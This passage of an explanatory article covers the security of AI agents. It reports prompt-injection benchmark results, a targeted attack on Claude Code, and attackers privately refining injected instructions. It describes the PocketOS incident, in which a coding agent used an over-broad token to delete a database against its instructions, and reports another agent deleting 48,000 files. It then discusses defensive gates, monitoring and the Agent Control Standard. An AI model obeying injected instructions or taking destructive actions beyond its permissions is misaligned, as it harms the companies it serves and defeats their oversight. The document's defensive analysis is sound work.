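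Outside tests are less reassuring. A review of 100 agents in commercial use found that only 11% withstood a single hostile document, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), with coding agents and those that operate a computer the most exposed. The review dates from June, and many of the agents may have run on older models. Attacks in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a more recent benchmark built on business tasks, have succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, also says that no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, standard attacks no longer work on that model, and better ones were needed to break it.

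A low score can also mislead because it is good evidence only about the attacks in the test. Anthropic hired an outside firm to try 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, on its coding agent, Claude Code, in the mode where it works without asking permission at each step. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that target and got it to work in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

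Even an accurate low rate may be too high for an agent that reads whatever strangers send. Taken at face value, OpenAI's figure means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after 24 tries and about a 95% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent. If they were, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 would have risen from 17.8% to 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200. Some combinations of attack and task are presumably much harder than others, so repeating attacks blindly helps less than this calculation suggests.

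But the unevenness also helps a patient attacker. An average of 2.87% could mean that every attack works one time in 35, or that about three attacks in a hundred work every time. In the second case, the attacker can test attacks in private until they find one that works reliably. Zenity prepared the Comet invitation this way, refining it on its own accounts until it worked across a wide range of ordinary requests. After that, Zenity Labs says, one attempt on the real target is enough. The agent's maker could notice the repeated testing, but the company whose employee receives the invitation sees only the final version.

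## The controls Raz and Zenity recommend

A company usually can't fix the models and browsers its employees use, so it has to limit the damage a hijacked or mistaken agent can do. In the talk KuppingerCole recorded, Raz grouped ways to do this into four pillars: observability, security posture management, detection and response, and inline prevention. He was short of time and gave each pillar only a few sentences. Zenity sells products for the same jobs, and its product pages give some of the detail he left out.

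### The four pillars

| Pillar | What it examines | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Which agents the company has, who uses them, and which tools and data they connect to | Continuously | Agents and accounts outside the company's view |
| Security posture management | Settings, sharing and permissions, compared with company policy | At build time and whenever settings change | Harmful use of an agent whose settings comply |
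| Detection and response | Conversations and actions | Usually afterwards, sometimes in real time | Damage done before the alert |
| Inline prevention | An action the agent is about to take | Before the action takes effect | Actions on platforms that don't let outside software step in, and harm that resembles normal work |

Checking settings one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. An agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends files outside the company might pass three separate checks, yet a stranger could use it to steal the records. Zenity's *Predicting Agent Risk Isn’t the Same As Proving It* describes a product that looks for such combinations and reports only those an attacker could exploit from start to finish. Each step of an attack can also look routine, so Zenity's detection software groups an agent's steps by conversation and assesses the whole sequence,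 according to the company's *See the Threat, Stop the Action*.

Raz said that detection usually depends on audit logs, which arrive late but still help investigators work out what happened. To block an attack in progress, security software has to sit in the channel the agent is using, and he said that not all vendors allow this. Gen, another security company, says that it may be able to block an action on one agent platform but not see it on another, because the second platform doesn't report it. A company's choice of agents therefore partly determines how much its security software can prevent.

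### Coding agents for all staff

Raz made new slides the day before the talk because coding agents had become the most pressing subject after he planned it. A coding agent writes and runs programs, opens files and issues commands on the user's computer, so it is useful for much more than software development. The security chief of a large financial company told Raz that its developers, who make up 25 to 30% of the workforce, already used coding agents, and that the company would now extend Claude to other staff. Raz said Zenity was doing the same.

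Suppose a bank does this. For observability, its IT department lists which employees run a coding agent, under which account and with which outside tools. The list will probably have gaps. For example, an accountant still waiting for a company licence may sign in with her personal account. Raz warned that her work data would then go to the provider under the terms of a cheap personal plan, which may allow training on it, and that the bank could break compliance rules without knowing. The provider's usage records for the bank presumably leave out her personal account, so the bank has to look for it on her computer or its own network.

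Posture management needs a policy to check against. The bank's policy might require company accounts, allow only approved tools and forbid the mode in which an agent works without asking permission. Raz recommended building such protections into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. IT can use its existing device management software to force the harness onto every work computer. When the accountant starts Claude, her computer downloads the bank's policy and applies it whether or not she agrees. This can keep her from using her personal account on her work laptop, but the policy doesn't apply to her laptop at home.

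Suppose she asks the agent to check a supplier's statement, and the file contains hidden instructions to upload the bank's client list to an outside site. Her settings comply with the policy, so posture management finds nothing wrong. Detection from delayed logs would show the security team what data was taken and which passwords to change, but only after the upload. Inline prevention could stop the upload because the site isn't on the bank's approved list, but it might still let the agent copy the client list to an approved shared folder that too many people can open.

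Asking the user for permission also works less well outside the software team. A developer may see that a command would delete a whole directory, but the accountant probably can't read the command, so her approval adds little protection. The bank would do better to block more actions outright for her than for a developer.

### Fixed gates and the PocketOS deletion

Raz thinks it is inadequate for the bank to just tell the model what not to do, because language models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different steps. A model may reach the right result by a route the company would never have approved, and the next version may behave differently. Raz said the only way to really control a model is to impose a deterministic framework on it, with gates. A gate is a check in ordinary software that always returns the same result for the same input, however the model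 arrived at the request.

Raz mentioned agents that had deleted a company's code or database, without naming any. One well-documented example is the incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder wrote on 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, assuming without checking that this would affect only staging.

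Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send the delete command. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately and made the backups appear to be gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

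The agent's instructions prohibited what it did. When the founder asked for an explanation, it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's explanation of its actions is poor evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the instructions didn't stop it. A token limited to staging would have, and Railway already offered tokens with that limit. The 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS reverse the mistake, and neither control depends on knowing why an agent tries to delete something.

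Nor was PocketOS a one-off. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Gates can fail to stop actions that nobody foresaw. This was partly the problem in the PocketOS case. Railway had foreseen accidental deletion and put a gate on its dashboard, but the agent took another route. A gate on the data itself would cover every route, and it should refuse whatever the company hasn't expressly allowed. The company then has to foresee what its agents should do, which is much easier than foreseeing everything that could go wrong. However, agents will sometimes stop at harmless steps that nobody thought to allow.

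An agent can still do harm through actions it is permitted to take. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is safe unless the agent has already read a confidential document in the same session. A gate can account for this if documents are correctly labelled for sensitivity and the software tracks the labels on what the agent has read. Such labels would not identify an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier.

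Zenity goes beyond fixed gates in its own products, using language models to judge intent in its detection software. The company criticises deterministic rules for setting off false alarms over ambiguous or legitimate language. This is hard to reconcile with Raz's claim that gates are the only way to control a model. The two positions are compatible if fixed rules are bad at judging language, which an attacker can endlessly reword, but good at limiting actions such as deletion. Model-based detection is then a useful addition as long as it can only add blocks, not lift them, so that an attacker who fools the detector still faces the gates.

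### What Zenity saw at 16 customers

Raz showed data from about 16 Zenity customers that covered both OWASP lists. He separated build time (how people had configured their agents and other AI tools) from runtime (what happened when people used them).

| OWASP list | Leading risks at build time | Leading risks at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 | Sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, misinformation | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning |
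| Agentic Top 10 | Tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, memory and context poisoning | Tool misuse and exploitation, human-agent trust exploitation |

He said Zenity saw much less under the agentic list because companies had been slower to adopt agents, though this had changed a lot in the previous couple of months.

The data give only a rough picture because the customers were hand-picked and the results include no counts. The leading risk in each group could be slightly more common than the next or a hundred times as common. The build-time findings are also configuration weaknesses rather than attacks, and Zenity markets its exposure product by arguing that many such findings are not exploitable.

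Zenity's classification is also open to question. OWASP uses "misinformation" for false output that people may believe, whereas Raz explained the build-time misinformation finding as a gap between what people think is happening and what is. Prompt injection is the top runtime risk on Zenity's LLM list, but Agent Goal Hijack, which it usually causes in an agent, is missing from the agentic list. Perhaps most of the injections failed, or people tried them on chatbots rather than agents. Supply-chain risk is not in any of the four groups, although Raz said in the same talk that supply-chain attacks happen all the time. Zenity may see fewer of them because its software monitors conversations and settings more than the code in downloaded packages.

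The 2026 edition of that list gives the LLM results some outside support. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. All three were among the leading risks in Raz's data, which he presented more than three months before OWASP announced the new ranking. This suggests that Zenity's customers face familiar problems, but it doesn't show how often they face them.

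### The Agent Control Standard

If inline prevention depends on vendors' cooperation, a common way for agent platforms to let outside software intervene would help. Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, co-created the Agent Control Standard for this purpose. It launched on 27 May 2026, six days after Raz's talk. Raz did not mention it in either of his sessions, so it is better evidence of Zenity's approach than of his.

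The standard relies on hooks, points where the agent's software pauses so that another program can decide how to handle an action. The Agent Control Standard project's launch announcement lists several events that trigger a hook, including when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or runs code. The deciding program, called a Guardian Agent, can allow, deny or modify the action before it takes effect. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, adds that it can also ask about an action or defer it.

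In one example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, apparently an earlier version of the same project, an agent is about to request every field of every customer record in a database. The hook fires, and the guardian rewrites the query to fetch only the names and ID numbers of up to 100 customers. In another, the guardian blocks a search for employees' Social Security numbers.

The standard also covers tracing and inventory. Tracing records the agent's decisions and actions in formats that security teams' existing tools can read. The inventory lists the agent's models, tools and data sources, and changes as the agent works. If an agent picks up a new tool to analyse a PDF, for instance, the tool appears on the list and the company can disable it.

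These parts would support all four of Raz's pillars, but they don't guarantee the fixed gates he wants. Fogel says each security vendor decides how to implement its controls. One vendor's guardian could apply fixed rules while another's consults a language model.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation, and OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* now presents the standard as part of the project. OWASP is a more neutral host, since two Zenity employees, Bargury and Lambros, coordinated the work at launch.

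There is little documented adoption of the standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, says it is adopting the standard across its platform, but Pillar is a founding contributor and sells agent security. WitnessAI, another vendor, has praised it. Hooks work only if the platforms that run agents provide them, and neither the launch announcement nor the donation announcement listed a platform that had committed to the standard. Fogel points out that many coding tools and agent frameworks already have hooks, so platforms wouldn't have to start from scratch.

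The software may also be some way behind the specification. An undated copy of the Agent Control Standard project's introductory file, which may be out of date, lists a working sample guardian as planned for version 1 and an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" as planned for version 3. At launch, the extension to coding agents, which Raz considered the most pressing case, was still in progress.

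Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. A company writes its rules in a portable file, and the software checks them at eight points between an agent's start-up and shutdown. In Microsoft's example, a rule stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, and the same file works for agents written in different programming languages. The software can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it, and Microsoft designed it to block the action if a check breaks.

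Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists development kits for four programming environments and includes a supporting statement from CrewAI, which makes a framework for building agents. This suggests that Microsoft's project is closer to everyday use, though the Agent Control Standard covers more because it also includes a live inventory.

### Raz's advice to security chiefs

In the conversation KuppingerCole recorded after the talk, Raz's main message was that companies need dedicated people to look after their agents. He wants them to work "almost on a daily basis" on following new attacks and protections and managing the company's move to AI. He considers a quarterly status meeting useless for this.

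Raz also gave reasons other than attackers' growing speed. A new model version can break tests that used to pass. A vendor can change its terms, as Anthropic did when it stopped customers from using other companies' harnesses. Raz said this disrupted people running OpenClaw. A model can also go offline, so a company that uses one in critical work needs a recovery plan. Raz warned that the replacement model may not work with the existing harness. If the company's gates are part of that harness, it could lose them during an outage, which is another reason to put the most important gates on the data.

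Raz's immediate advice to security chiefs was to accept that they can't keep AI out. Employees will find a way to use it, he said, and then the security team won't be able to see what they are doing. He advised answering requests with "yes, but" or "yes, and", and using employees' enthusiasm to push for better adoption. This is sensible, since a ban could easily produce more people like the accountant with a personal account. Raz also said that a company without AI will lose its edge and fade away, but he offered no evidence for this forecast, and it suits a company that sells agent security.

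Government advice is more cautious. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance on adopting agents. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarises it as starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, keeping human oversight, and expecting agents to behave unexpectedly until testing methods improve. A security chief could follow this guidance and still say "yes, but", though giving every employee a coding agent at once would be harder to reconcile with it.

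### Prevention and decisions

While discussing compromised software libraries, where a company can do everything right and still run infected code, Raz told Care that security people have always said prevention is "never going to happen" and that the job is detection. At most an hour earlier, he had named inline prevention as a pillar. He probably meant that nobody can keep every attacker out, which is compatible with blocking a harmful action once an attacker is in. But detection is a poor fallback when agents work this fast. At PocketOS, even a perfect alert would have reached someone after the database was deleted. Only a gate before the deletion or a way to undo it would have helped.

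Raz closed the talk by saying that because a computer can't be held accountable, it should never make a decision. That is harder to reconcile with his advice, because agents make decisions all the time. He can't have meant that a person should approve every step, since that would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

A workable version would let the agent choose among actions that a named person has allowed in advance, but require it to send anything irreversible to a human for approval. Microsoft's "escalate" verdict supports this arrangement. However, human approval is less useful when the reviewer pays little attention. Raz said that developers no longer read the code their agents write, and one of the two leading agentic risks he reported at runtime was human-agent trust exploitation, in which people believe a manipulated agent. People who approve whatever the agent proposes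 are accountable for decisions they haven't really made.
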